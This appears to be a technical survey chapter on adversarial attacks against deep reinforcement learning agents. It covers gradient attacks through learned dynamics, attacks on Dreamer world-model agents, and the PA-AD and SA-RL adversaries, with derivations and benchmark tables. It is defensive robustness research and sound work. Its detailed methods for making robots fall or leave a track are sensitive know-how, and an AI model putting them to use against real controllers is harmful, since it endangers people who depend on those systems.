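In a deterministic environment without discounting, an action attack gives $a_t = \pi(s_t)+\delta_t$ and $s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t)$. If the attacker changes only $\delta_0$, by a tiny amount, the change spreads as follows.

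1. The first action changes by the same amount, which changes the first reward by $\partial r_0/\partial a_0$ per unit of perturbation.
2. The next state changes by $B_0 = \partial F/\partial a_0$ per unit.
3. Every later state passes the change on in two ways: the environment carries it forward, and the victim reacts to it with a different action. Together they multiply the change by
$$M_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_t} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s_t}.$$
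4. Every later reward also responds both to the state and to the victim's reaction, with slope
$$g_t = \frac{\partial r_t}{\partial s_t} + \frac{\partial r_t}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s_t}.$$

Adding up the effects on all the rewards gives

$$\frac{dG}{d\delta_0} = \frac{\partial r_0}{\partial a_0} + g_1 B_0 + g_2 M_1 B_0 + g_3 M_2 M_1 B_0 + \dots$$

With discounting, the term for step $t$ is also multiplied by $\gamma^t$. When states and actions contain several numbers, $B$ and $M$ are Jacobians, matrices containing the slope of every output with respect to every input. Ant's positions and velocities total 29 numbers, so each $M_t$ has 29 rows and 29 columns.

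In the earlier three-step example, the environment adds the action to the state, so its slopes with respect to the state and the action are both 1. The policy's slope is −0.5, which gives $B = 1$ and $M = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The reward $-s^2$ has slope $-2s$. Without an attack, the states are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the slopes of the three rewards are −1, −0.5 and −0.25.

| Perturbation | Effect on reward 1 | Effect on reward 2 | Effect on reward 3 | Slope of the return |
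|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_0$ | −1 | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | −0.25 × 0.25 = −0.0625 | −1.3125 |
| $\delta_1$ | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125 | −0.625 |
| $\delta_2$ | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In a direct calculation, setting $\delta_0$ to 0.01 lowers the return by 0.01326, close to the 0.01313 that the slope predicts. An attacker who left out the victim's corrections would use $M = 1$ and get a slope of −1.75 for the first perturbation.

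Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass from the end of the episode. It computes $\lambda_t = g_t + \lambda_{t+1}M_t$, the slope of the remaining return with respect to the state. In the example, this gives −0.25 at step 3, −0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.625 at step 2, and −1 + 0.5 × (−0.625) = −1.3125 at step 1. Estimating the slopes for all 8,000 torques in an Ant episode by changing one torque at a time would take 8,001 simulated episodes.

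For an observation attack, the gradient also includes the policy's slope at that step as a factor. In the example, the policy's slope is −0.5, and the gradients become 0.66, 0.31 and 0.13. They are positive, so the attacker again lowers the observation.

For larger pushes, the attacker has to recompute the slopes along the perturbed trajectory. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, one very large gradient step and a projection give the plan (0.89, 0.42, 0.17) and a return of −3.71, as before. On the new trajectory, the slopes are (−4.26, −2.97, −1.46). A second step gives the plan (0.79, 0.55, 0.27) and a return of −3.85. A third gives (0.75, 0.58, 0.31) and −3.86, which matches the lowest possible return to two decimals. LAS can't improve its plan this way because its simulation follows the undisturbed trajectory.

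### Long products of slopes

The effect of $\delta_0$ on the reward at step 50 contains the product of 49 Jacobians. If each is about 0.5, as in the example, about a millionth of the perturbation remains after 20 steps, and the full product is practically zero. If each is 1.2, the perturbation grows about 9,100-fold after 50 steps. A Jacobian that is a matrix can shrink a change in one direction and enlarge a change in another.

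A vanishing gradient can be accurate. If the victim corrects small disturbances, a small early push has almost no effect later on. But the gradient doesn't reveal that a push ten times as large would tip the robot over and end the episode. A search that starts from zero perturbation can therefore stop before its pushes are large enough to make the robot fall.

An exploding gradient is accurate only for tiny perturbations. If the gradient has a factor of 9,100, a push of 0.001 should by its estimate move the state by 9.1, but the robot would hit a joint limit or the floor long before that. If the budget limits the total perturbation across all time steps, the attacker would also use nearly all of it on the first few, where the gradients are much larger. Dividing the gradient by its size, or keeping only its signs, prevents enormous updates but doesn't correct a misleading direction.

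Attackers can avoid long products by planning over a short window of $H$ steps. A short window cuts off the later rewards, however. Counting only the next reward in the example would give slopes of −1, −0.5 and −0.25, and the first is about a quarter too small. The objective that Lee and colleagues set for LAS does include the rewards after the window, but simulating only $H$ steps can't measure them. A learned value function can stand in for them:

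$$\min_{\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{H-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^H V(s_H).$$

With $H = 1$, this is $r + \gamma V(s')$, the definition of Q, so minimising Q is the one-step case of planning through a model. Each additional step in the window replaces part of Q's forecast with an explicit calculation that includes the attacker's later perturbations. After the window, $V$ still gives the return as if the attack had stopped.

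### When the model is wrong

A learned model's predictions drift away from the real trajectory because each prediction starts from the previous one. If every prediction is off by up to $e$ and each step multiplies existing errors by $m$, the error after $n$ steps can reach

$$e\,(1 + m + m^2 + \dots + m^{n-1}).$$

This never exceeds $2e$ for $m = 0.5$. After 20 steps, it grows to $20e$ for $m = 1$ and to about $187e$ for $m = 1.2$.

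Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate slopes either. Suppose the model's prediction differs from the truth by $0.01\sin(100a)$. The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by as much as 1, which can reverse the slope's sign. The search also tends to take the victim into states that are rare in recordings of its ordinary behaviour, so the model has little training data for them.

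Even so, a crude model can be good enough, because finding the right perturbation matters more to the attacker than predicting the return accurately. In the three-step example, suppose the attacker's model multiplies the state by 0.6 at each step instead of the true 0.5. The model predicts a return of −5.08 for its best plan, but the plan actually achieves −3.86. The plan is still (0.73, 0.59, 0.33), the same to two decimals as the best plan for the true system.

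Replanning from the real state at each step further limits the effect of prediction errors, because they can accumulate only within one planning window. The controller in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) draws many random action sequences, uses a learned model to predict the total reward of each, executes the first action of the best one and replans. An attacker could use the same method to look for the lowest reward. It needs no gradients, so vanishing and exploding gradients don't affect it, but random sampling becomes inefficient as the number of actuators and steps grows.

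### Steering the victim towards a failure state

In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) proposed what they describe as the first two-step attack based on learned dynamics. In tests on four simulated tasks (Cartpole, Fish, Walker and Humanoid), it was more effective and efficient than model-free attacks, both at lowering performance and at driving agents into unsafe states.

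Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, a group that includes Weng, extended the idea to teams of agents that share one reward. In their version of Ant, for instance, four agents control one leg each. The attack, c-MBA, perturbs the observations of one or more agents and minimises the distance between the predicted next state and a chosen failure state:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} d\big(F(s_t, \pi(s_t+\delta)),\, s_{\text{fail}}\big).$$

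As with MinQ, only the policy receives the perturbed state. The gradient passes through the distance, the model and the policy, and involves no product of Jacobians over time.

The choice of failure state lets the attack account for longer-term consequences. For the two-legged Walker, the researchers chose a torso height of zero, since a fall ends the episode. For Ant, they chose zero forward and sideways velocity. A second version of the attack doesn't need a hand-picked target. It finds the recorded transition with the lowest reward and targets the state that followed. This version often matched or outperformed the hand-picked targets. But a single low reward doesn't always identify the state with the worst future, as the earlier example of Ant's violent push showed.

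Pham and colleagues trained the dynamics model on a million transitions per environment, collected with both the victim's policy and a random policy. The random actions keep the model from learning only the victim's usual behaviour. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 on one agent in Ant, c-MBA lowered the team's reward about nine times as much as uniform noise and six times as much as Gaussian noise. It also lowered the reward 66% more than an attack that trained an adversarial policy to choose harmful actions and then perturbed the observations to induce them. In one illustrated episode, c-MBA flipped the robot over after 440 steps, while the other attacks left it walking.

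They also tested how accurate the model has to be. On held-out transitions, the mean squared error was 1.24 for an untrained network, 0.79 after a single pass through 200,000 transitions, and 0.33 after full training. The attack did about equally well with either trained model. The test covered one agent in one environment, and c-MBA predicts only one step ahead, so the result doesn't show that a rough model would be enough to plan over 20 steps.

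Another experiment shows the drawback of looking only one step ahead. When the attacker could choose which agents to perturb, the "greedy" method tried every possible set at each step and kept the one whose predicted next state was nearest to failure. In most cases this did less damage than attacking the best fixed set of agents throughout. In a version of HalfCheetah with six agents, a neural network trained to choose the victims lowered the reward 35% more than the greedy method did. The greedy method checks every set, so the problem is probably its objective, since getting closer to failure at the next step isn't the same as lowering the return.

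### Learning the attack from recordings

The attack by Fan and colleagues also looks one step ahead, but needs neither the victim's weights nor a hand-picked failure state. The attacker works with three learned models:

- a surrogate policy $\hat\pi$, which stands in for the victim;
- a dynamics model $F$, fitted to 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour;
- a constraint score $\hat c$, which should be high in states that a safe controller avoids.

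The attacker learns the score by training a network to output −1 for states in the recordings and +1 for states that the surrogate policy visits while it trains on the task. The surrogate then learns to earn reward while keeping its score low, and the attacker updates the score again. Because the training uses no labels for real safety violations, the network learns how the two sets of states differ, which may or may not correspond to danger.

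At each control step of the attack, the attacker maximises $\hat c\big(F(o_t, \hat\pi(o_t+\delta))\big)$ over $\delta$, starting from $\delta = 0$ and taking 25 sign-gradient steps of $0.05\epsilon$. The gradient is again a product of three factors: the slopes of the surrogate policy, of the dynamics with respect to the action, and of the score. The attacker sends the victim only the final perturbation, without testing any candidates on it first.

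The quality of the surrogate policy determines how much the attacker loses by not having the victim's weights. The next table gives the mean safety cost per episode for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.10. Episodes last at most 300 steps, and each step adds at most 1 to the cost. The figures for the surrogate are averages over 50 episodes, and the others are averages over 20.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Gradient through the surrogate | Gradient through the victim |
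|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

In CarCircle, the attack worked almost as well through the surrogate as through the victim's own network. In DroneRun, the attack through the surrogate did less damage than random noise, although the same objective was very effective with the victim's gradients. The dynamics model and the score were therefore adequate in DroneRun, and the problem was the surrogate policy.

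The learned score helped. When Fan and colleagues shuffled the labels before training the score, the damage done by the attack with the victim's gradients fell from 267.1 to 83.9 in DroneRun and from 68.8 to 14.9 in DroneCircle. The full attack outperformed random noise in 12 conditions, and in seven of those it also outperformed two attacks that used the victim's critics.

The attack aims to cause safety violations, which don't necessarily lower the return. On MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the return was 256.5 without an attack and 246.7 at the largest budget, 0.007, while the cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93. In DroneRun, increasing the budget from 0.05 to 0.20 raised the return under attack from 829 to 964 and the cost from 8.7 to 256. An attacker who wants a low return would need to replace the constraint score with a prediction of reward or value.

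The attacker can use recordings of a different safe policy for the same task instead of recordings of the victim. In 33 tests of this on the four tasks in the table, the median cost was 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its policy received 128 numbers that summarised the camera image, plus the forward speed and turning rate, and the attacker altered these numbers by up to 0.1 each. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. Two attacks that used the same surrogate but only maximised the change in its action succeeded in 10 of 25 runs, and random perturbations succeeded in none of five. The dynamics model was far from perfect, with a prediction error of 0.20, compared with 0.74 for assuming that nothing changes. An attack on the victim's own cost critic made the robot leave the track in only 3 of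 10 runs, because the critic's output barely changed within the perturbation budget. Predicting the next observation and scoring it gave a more useful gradient.

### Agents with a built-in model

Some victims already contain a differentiable model of their environment. Dreamer agents compress each camera image and combine it with a memory, called the latent state, that summarises their past observations and actions. A learned dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and the agents train on sequences that this model generates. The policy and the value estimate take the latent state as input.

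If the agent has memory, a perturbation can also affect later steps through that memory. A false image at step 40 changes the action, and so the environment, but it also changes the latent state that the agent carries into step 41. The perturbation can therefore affect later steps even if it doesn't change the current action. The derivation above still works if $s_t$ includes both the environment's state and the agent's memory, although this makes the Jacobians larger.

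An attacker with the victim's weights could in principle backpropagate through an imagined sequence and plan several perturbations together. Three recent projects on such agents use simpler methods. *CIVA* and *ARB4WM* optimise the perturbation to each image separately, and *WMAttack* searches over the settings of existing attacks.

### Restricting the search to a few directions

*CIVA* reduces the search from the 12,288 numbers in a 64-by-64 image with three colour channels to 32. Before the attack, the attacker runs the victim undisturbed and, for each of 600 frames, computes an ordinary PGD perturbation that lowers the victim's value estimate. These perturbations form a table with 600 rows and 12,288 columns, and singular value decomposition finds the 32 directions that best reproduce the rows. In all three test environments, these directions accounted for more than 95% of the sum of the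 table's squared entries.

During the attack, every perturbation is a weighted sum of those directions, $\delta_t = V\alpha_t$, where the columns of $V$ are the directions and $\alpha_t$ holds 32 coefficients. The slope for each coefficient is the pixel gradient's component along its direction. For a three-pixel image with the single direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, a pixel gradient of $(1, 2, 5)$ gives a slope of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. The third pixel has the largest gradient, but the search can't change it because the direction's third entry is 0.

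After each of eight gradient steps, the attacker converts the coefficients to pixels, clips them to the budget and converts them back. The attacker then blends the result with the previous frame's coefficients:

$$\alpha_t = 0.75\,\alpha_{t-1} + 0.25\,\alpha_t^\star,$$

where $\alpha_t^\star$ is the outcome of the search. If the best coefficients suddenly change, the perturbation covers about 76% of the distance in five frames.

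A few directions can suffice because the image affects the value estimate only through the agent's internal state, which has far fewer dimensions than the image. For any one frame, the possible gradients therefore lie in a much smaller space. That space changes from frame to frame, so the method also relies on successive images being similar.

The next table gives the returns of DreamerV3 agents under an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget of 24/255 per pixel. Crafter is a survival game that rewards the agent for unlocking achievements. Each figure is the mean over five episodes, and the attacks began at step 200.

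| Attack | Walking robot | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 | 10.1 |
| MAD | 935 | 7 | 8.1 |
| DAPGD, maximises the change in action probabilities | 773 | 19 | 9.1 |
| PA-AD, a trained adversary | 787 | 17 | 8.1 |
| Illusory, favours plausible images | 795 | 16 | 8.1 |
| UAP-RL, one fixed pattern for every frame | 731 | 18 | 7.1 |
| *CIVA* | 704 | 3 | 7.1 |

Because the attack starts late, the drop in total reward understates the damage. If the walking robot earns reward at a steady rate, it collected about 190 points before the attack, so *CIVA* removed about a third of the reward it would have earned afterward.

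In variants of the attack on the walking robot, using 32 random directions gave a return of 887, so having few directions isn't enough by itself. Searching all the pixels without smoothing gave 832. Keeping the chosen directions but removing the smoothing gave 697, slightly lower than the full method, so smoothing reduces the perturbation's flicker without adding to the damage.

The result for the full-pixel search is surprising, because that search can produce every perturbation available to the restricted one. With unlimited computation, it would lower the value estimate at least as much in any given frame. Eight steps may be too few to search 12,288 dimensions. Minimizing the value estimate in each frame may also not minimize the return, and reusing the same directions may have a more lasting effect on the agent's memory. A single fixed pattern worked well on the walking robot, which supports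 this second explanation, though the same pattern did little in Pong.

*CIVA* also reports that restricting the search makes the attack about ten times faster per frame, and attributes the speedup to having fewer variables. That can't be the whole explanation, since each step still requires computing a pixel gradient through the victim's network.

The DreamerV3 agent still won at Pong under every attack, whereas the deep Q-network described earlier lost every point under a much smaller budget. DreamerV3's memory may make it harder to attack, but the agents also differ in training and image size, and a stronger search might do more damage.

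### Attacking different parts of the agent

*ARB4WM*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares five objectives for attacking four Dreamer-type agents:

- change the action distribution as much as possible;
- make the choice of action as random as possible;
- lower the value estimate;
- move the latent state away from its value for the clean image;
- increase the disagreement between the latent state that the agent predicted and the one it infers from the new image.

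Each attack uses either one FGSM step or ten PGD steps per image. For each of the 80 combinations of agent and task, the researchers averaged the score over budgets and both search methods. Lowering the value estimate did the most damage in 32 combinations, randomising the action in 28 and changing the action distribution in 12. The two objectives that disrupt the model's internal consistency, by targeting the latent state and its dynamics, were also harmful but did the most damage in only four combinations each.

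The next table shows R2-Dreamer's scores on four simulated control tasks. R2-Dreamer is, on average, the most robust of the four agents. Each score is out of 1,000 and is an average over $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0 to 0.12.

| Frames attacked | Random noise | Value estimate | Action distribution | Action randomness | Latent state | Prediction mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 912 | 442 | 487 | 500 | 540 | 607 |
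| First half | 935 | 678 | 692 | 707 | 720 | 763 |
| Second half | 936 | 737 | 749 | 820 | 776 | 826 |

The averages include the unattacked score, so they understate the damage at the largest budget. Attacking the first half of the episode did more harm than attacking the second half. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to corrupted memory that persists after the attack stops. But early perturbations also have more time to affect the physical state, as in the three-step example, where the victim has no memory. To separate the two effects, one could stop the attack and replace the agent's latent state with a clean one.

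Perturbations optimised against one agent also worked against others. On a task where an arm reaches for a target, images optimised against the Dreamer-InfoNCE agent reduced the other three agents' average scores to about 240 out of 1,000, for budgets from 0 to 0.16.

### Searching over attack settings

The strength of an attack also depends on choices such as the number of steps and restarts. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates these choices. It selects among existing attack methods and adjusts the settings, including the budget $\epsilon$. It starts from settings that worked on similar tasks, runs episodes with each candidate, and uses a language model to propose the next ones. Candidates score higher if they cause a large drop in return and frequent changes of action, and lower if they take long to run or give inconsistent results.

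On 26 Atari games with DreamerV3 agents, the selected attacks achieved an average normalised drop in return of 1.03, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen settings and 0.50 for another automated search. On 20 continuous-control tasks, the respective drops were 0.68, 0.35 and 0.32. A drop above 1 is presumably possible because some games have negative scores. The search could also choose a larger $\epsilon$, so these figures can't establish whether *WMAttack* finds better perturbations than *CIVA* does at the same $\epsilon$.

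It is also unclear how much each part of the system contributes. In a separate comparison on Atari, the full system produced a drop of 0.67, and it still produced 0.62 without retrieving earlier settings or refining them from feedback. With refinement but no retrieval, the drop was only 0.35. The choice of language model mattered more, with average drops ranging from 0.72 to 1.03. The most effective attack method also differed between the two sets of tasks, so an agent that resists one attack with one choice of settings may still be vulnerable to another.

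## Searching over actions to perturb observations

An observation attack changes what the victim sees, so it affects the environment only through the victim's actions. If the victim has no memory, two false observations that lead to the same action have the same effect on the return. The attacker can therefore first find the action that would most reduce the victim's return over the rest of the episode, then look for an allowed observation that makes the victim choose it.

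The exact gradient derived in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* has this structure. Let a rule $\nu_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ turn the true state into a false observation. Then

$$\nabla_\phi V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi(a_t \mid \nu_\phi(s_t))\Big],$$

where $Q$ assumes that the attack continues. The false observation appears only inside the probability of the victim's action. $Q$ contains all the consequences, and it depends on the true state and the action.

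### How much smaller the search becomes

Atari agents commonly receive the last four video frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. They choose from at most 18 actions. In the older release of Ant, the policy receives 111 observation numbers and outputs eight torques.

| Victim | Observations, one step | Actions, one step | Observations, 1,000 steps | Actions, 1,000 steps |
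|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari agent | 28,224 numbers | 1 choice out of 18 | 28.2 million numbers | 1,000 choices |
| Ant | 111 numbers | 8 numbers | 111,000 numbers | 8,000 numbers |

If an Atari agent samples its actions at random, the attacker searches over 18 probabilities, one for each action. These must add up to 1, so the attacker can choose only 17 of them independently.

Searching over actions reduces the number of options at each step but doesn't shorten the horizon. Choosing one of 18 actions at each of 1,000 steps still allows about $10^{1255}$ sequences, so the attacker has to learn or plan. An attacker that learns a rule has a smaller output but still has to read the whole state before each decision.

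The reduction is exact only under some conditions. If the victim has memory, two observations that cause the same action now may lead to different actions later. Under a total budget, one observation may also use more of the budget than the other. The attacker then needs to find the smallest perturbation that produces each action and weigh the harm from the action against the size of the perturbation.

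### Which actions are within reach

In the three-step example, the victim outputs −0.5 times the state it observes. Shifting the observation by $\delta$ shifts the action by $-0.5\delta$, so an observation budget of $\epsilon$ allows action shifts of at most $0.5\epsilon$. The best action attack under a total $\ell_2$ budget of 1 was (0.73, 0.59, 0.33). An observation attacker needs a budget of 2 to produce the same shifts, by changing the observations by (−1.46, −1.18, −0.66).

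With several actuators, perturbing the observations may not be able to produce every combination of action changes. Suppose one sensor reading sets the commands to two motors, with slopes of −0.5 and 0.2. With an observation budget of 0.3, the possible changes in the two commands lie on a line between (−0.15, 0.06) and (0.15, −0.06). No false reading can raise both commands, but an attacker who perturbs the actions directly could do so with a limit of 0.05.

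Ant's 111 readings give the attacker more freedom, and their small effects can add up. If a torque had a slope of 0.05 with respect to each reading, a budget of 0.15 per reading could shift that torque by 0.83, almost half of its range from −1 to 1.

Undefended Atari agents seem easy to attack. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) randomly picked an action other than the one a Pong agent preferred, then ran 100 steps of PGD to make the agent choose it. With a budget of 0.005 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, they succeeded every time. The same attack on an image classifier with a similar network succeeded in only 15% of cases.

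### A director and an actor

Sun and colleagues built an attack on the reduction and named it Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD). The director is a policy that the attacker trains by reinforcement learning. Its output specifies how the victim's behaviour should change. The actor is a gradient search that needs no training, and it looks for an observation that produces this change. At each time step:

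1. The director reads the true state $s_t$ and outputs a target $d_t$.
2. The actor uses the victim's gradients to find an observation $\tilde s_t$ within $\epsilon$ of $s_t$ that moves the victim towards the target.
3. The victim receives $\tilde s_t$ and acts. The environment moves to $s_{t+1}$ and pays the reward $r_t$.
4. The attacker records $(s_t, d_t, -r_t, s_{t+1})$ and uses these records to improve the director.

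The actor, the victim and the environment together form the director's decision process. If $g(d,s)$ is the observation the actor finds, the next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid g(d,s))\,P(s' \mid s,a)$. The director's reward is the negative of the victim's, so it learns to cause losses many steps later, which one-step attacks can't do.

The form of the target depends on the victim.

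- If the victim always takes its most probable action, the target is one of the available actions. The actor maximises the gap between that action's probability and the highest probability among the others. A positive gap means that the victim takes the target action.
- If the victim has continuous actions, the target is a complete action, such as eight torques. The actor minimises the distance $\|\pi(\tilde s) - d\|$.
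- If the victim samples from a list of actions, the target is a direction in which to move its probabilities. The actor moves them as far as the budget allows in that direction.

### Why a direction is enough

In the last case, the director can't specify a small change because a direction has no length. Sun and colleagues study the set of all policies that the attacker can turn the victim into, each of the form $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s) = \pi(\cdot \mid h(s))$, where $h(s)$ is an allowed false observation. A policy lies on the outermost boundary of this set if, in every state, the attacker can't push the probabilities any further from the original in the same direction. They prove that this boundary always contains a strongest attack, so the director never needs to specify a small change.

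Suppose that in one state the victim takes three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the returns that follow under continued attack are 4, 10 and 1. The expected return is 5.5. If the attacker can move the probabilities by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 0.1, the best result is about (0.615, 0.223, 0.162), which lowers the expected return to 4.85. Moving half as far in the same direction would lower it by half as much. Using the same distance to make the preferred action less likely would raise the expected return to 5.62, because much of the lost probability goes to the action with a return of 10.

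The proof relies on the fact that if the victim's action probabilities in one state move along a straight line while its behaviour in every other state stays fixed, its value either never rises or never falls along the way. Suppose a strongest attack stops short of the boundary in some state. If pushing further raised the victim's value, going back to the original probabilities would lower it, and the attack would not have been the strongest. Pushing further therefore can't raise the victim's value, so the attacker can go to the boundary without weakening the attack.

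A smaller change in the observation can change the action more than a larger one. Suppose that shifting a reading by $x$ moves a torque by $x - 5x^2$. With a budget of 0.15, the full shift moves the torque by 0.0375, but a shift of 0.1 moves it by 0.05.

The optimality theorem for PA-AD follows from the boundary theorem. At least one strongest attack lies on the boundary, the director can choose its direction in every state, and an exact actor then produces it. Occasionally the best choice is to leave the victim's action probabilities unchanged. The formal definition of the boundary excludes this case, but the actor's rule allows it, because leaving the probabilities unchanged is the actor's only solution when no false observation moves them in the chosen direction.

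The argument is simpler for victims with deterministic policies. The director can choose any action that an allowed perturbation can induce, and an exact actor finds an observation that makes the victim take that action. Choosing the actions is then an ordinary decision process, and its optimal policy gives the strongest attack.

### How the actor searches in practice

The exact search for a victim that samples its actions is difficult because few observations move the probabilities in precisely the required direction. Sun and colleagues replace the strict condition with a bonus and maximise

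$$\|\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s) - \pi(\cdot \mid s)\| + \lambda\,\mathrm{cos}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s) - \pi(\cdot \mid s),\, d\big).$$

The cosine is 1 if the change points in the direction $d$ and −1 if it points the opposite way. The change is zero at the true observation and has no direction there, so a gradient search must start slightly away from it. The result depends little on $\lambda$. For values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5, the attacked score stayed between −18 and −20 in Pong and between −2,239 and −2,597 in Ant.

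*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes this second stage as a numerical approximation. That description fits the main experiments, where the actor takes a single FGSM step. FGSM uses the full budget on every input, even when a smaller perturbation would reach the target. In the linear example, a victim in state 1 outputs −0.5. If the director's target is −0.45, an observation of 0.9 would produce it, but FGSM with a budget of 0.3 moves the observation to 0.7, and the victim outputs −0.35.

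The director can partly compensate for such errors. It trains on the rewards that follow the actor's real output, so it learns which targets reduce the victim's reward, whether or not the victim does what the target specified. But it can only find the best attack that the actor can produce.

Small changes to the actor can also remove the director's influence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) uses PA-AD's scheme of a learned worst action followed by an FGSM step, but it also lists an objective for deterministic policies that contains only the distance $\|\pi(\tilde s) - \pi(s)\|$ and not the director's target. An attack that followed this objective literally would be a form of MAD.

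### Learning the observation directly

The main alternative is to skip the reduction and train an adversary to output the observation perturbation directly. Xiao and colleagues trained a perturbation network on the reversed reward in 2019. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* later developed the idea into an attack on simulated robots. Sun and colleagues call this attack SA-RL.

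The adversary is a neural network that takes the true state as input and outputs a vector $\Delta$ with one entry for each number in the observation. The attacker projects $s + \Delta$ into the allowed ball, feeds the result to the victim and gives the adversary the reward $-r_t$. Any standard training method can improve the network, and the experiments used PPO. The attacker does not need the victim's weights or gradients, because the victim is part of the adversary's training environment.

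The 2021 paper first demonstrates the idea on a grid with a goal worth +1 and traps worth −1, where the adversary may report only a neighbouring cell. The agent reaches the goal when there is no adversary, but under the best adversary it repeatedly runs into a trap, so its undiscounted reward falls without limit. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the robust-critic attack had mostly made the robots stop moving, whereas SA-RL made them travel backwards and receive negative rewards.

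*CIVA* lists PA-AD as a baseline but describes an adversary that outputs the perturbation directly, which is SA-RL's design. That baseline's modest results against DreamerV3 are therefore not good evidence about PA-AD's design, which uses a director and an actor.

### PA-AD and SA-RL with equal budgets

Sun and colleagues compared the two attacks on two kinds of Atari victims: deep Q-networks (DQN) and agents trained with A2C, a method that learns action probabilities to sample from. Both attacks trained for 5 million frames against the DQN victims and 10 million against the A2C victims. The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The one-step column shows whichever of four one-step attacks did the most damage.

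| Victim and game | Budget | No attack | Best one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |
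| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 74 | 353 | 44 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 5,410 | 36,550 | 2,773 |

PA-AD produced the lowest average reward in all 13 combinations of victim and game that Sun and colleagues tested. The DQN victim in Pong lost every point under PA-AD and almost none under SA-RL. But good one-step attacks were sometimes nearly as strong. In Seaquest, the victim averaged 2,337 under a one-step attack and 2,304 under PA-AD, a difference smaller than the sampling error.

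The budgets are extremely small. In Pong, the budget of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image. An attacker couldn't make such a small change through a camera or a screen, and would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software after it has scaled the image. The results still show how sensitive the networks are.

The robots' observations contain far fewer numbers, and SA-RL did much better there. The next table shows the average returns of PPO victims over 50 episodes under $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budgets.

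| Robot | Observation numbers | Budget | No attack | MAD | Robust critic | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD had its largest advantage on Ant, where it also shrinks the search the most, from 111 numbers to eight. On HalfCheetah, it shrinks the search only from 17 numbers to six, one per motor, and SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD. An imprecise FGSM step could easily cancel out the benefit of a small reduction.

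Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD adversaries with different settings and report the strongest. The SA-RL figures are the same as in the original paper, which also reports the lowest return over several settings. Each figure in this table therefore comes from the strongest adversary found by tuning, and an adversary from a typical training run would do less damage.

### Why an optimal formulation can lose

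Sun and colleagues call an attack's formulation optimal if every exact solution to its objective is a strongest attack. SA-RL and PA-AD meet this definition. MAD, MinQ and the attacks that target the preferred or worst action don't, and Sun and colleagues construct small environments in which each of them can fail to reach the minimum reward. Yet in Pong, several of these one-step attacks greatly reduced the policy's reward, while SA-RL barely reduced it.

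The definition describes the solution but not how hard it is to find. An untrained SA-RL adversary behaves much like random noise, and random noise with the same budget left the Pong score at 21. If nearly every perturbation leaves the victim's behaviour unchanged, the rewards hardly vary and the adversary has almost nothing to learn from. PA-AD's actor uses the victim's gradients from the first step, so even an untrained director changes the victim's actions and can begin to learn which changes lower the victim's reward. On Ant, PA-AD had already reduced the return substantially at the start of training.

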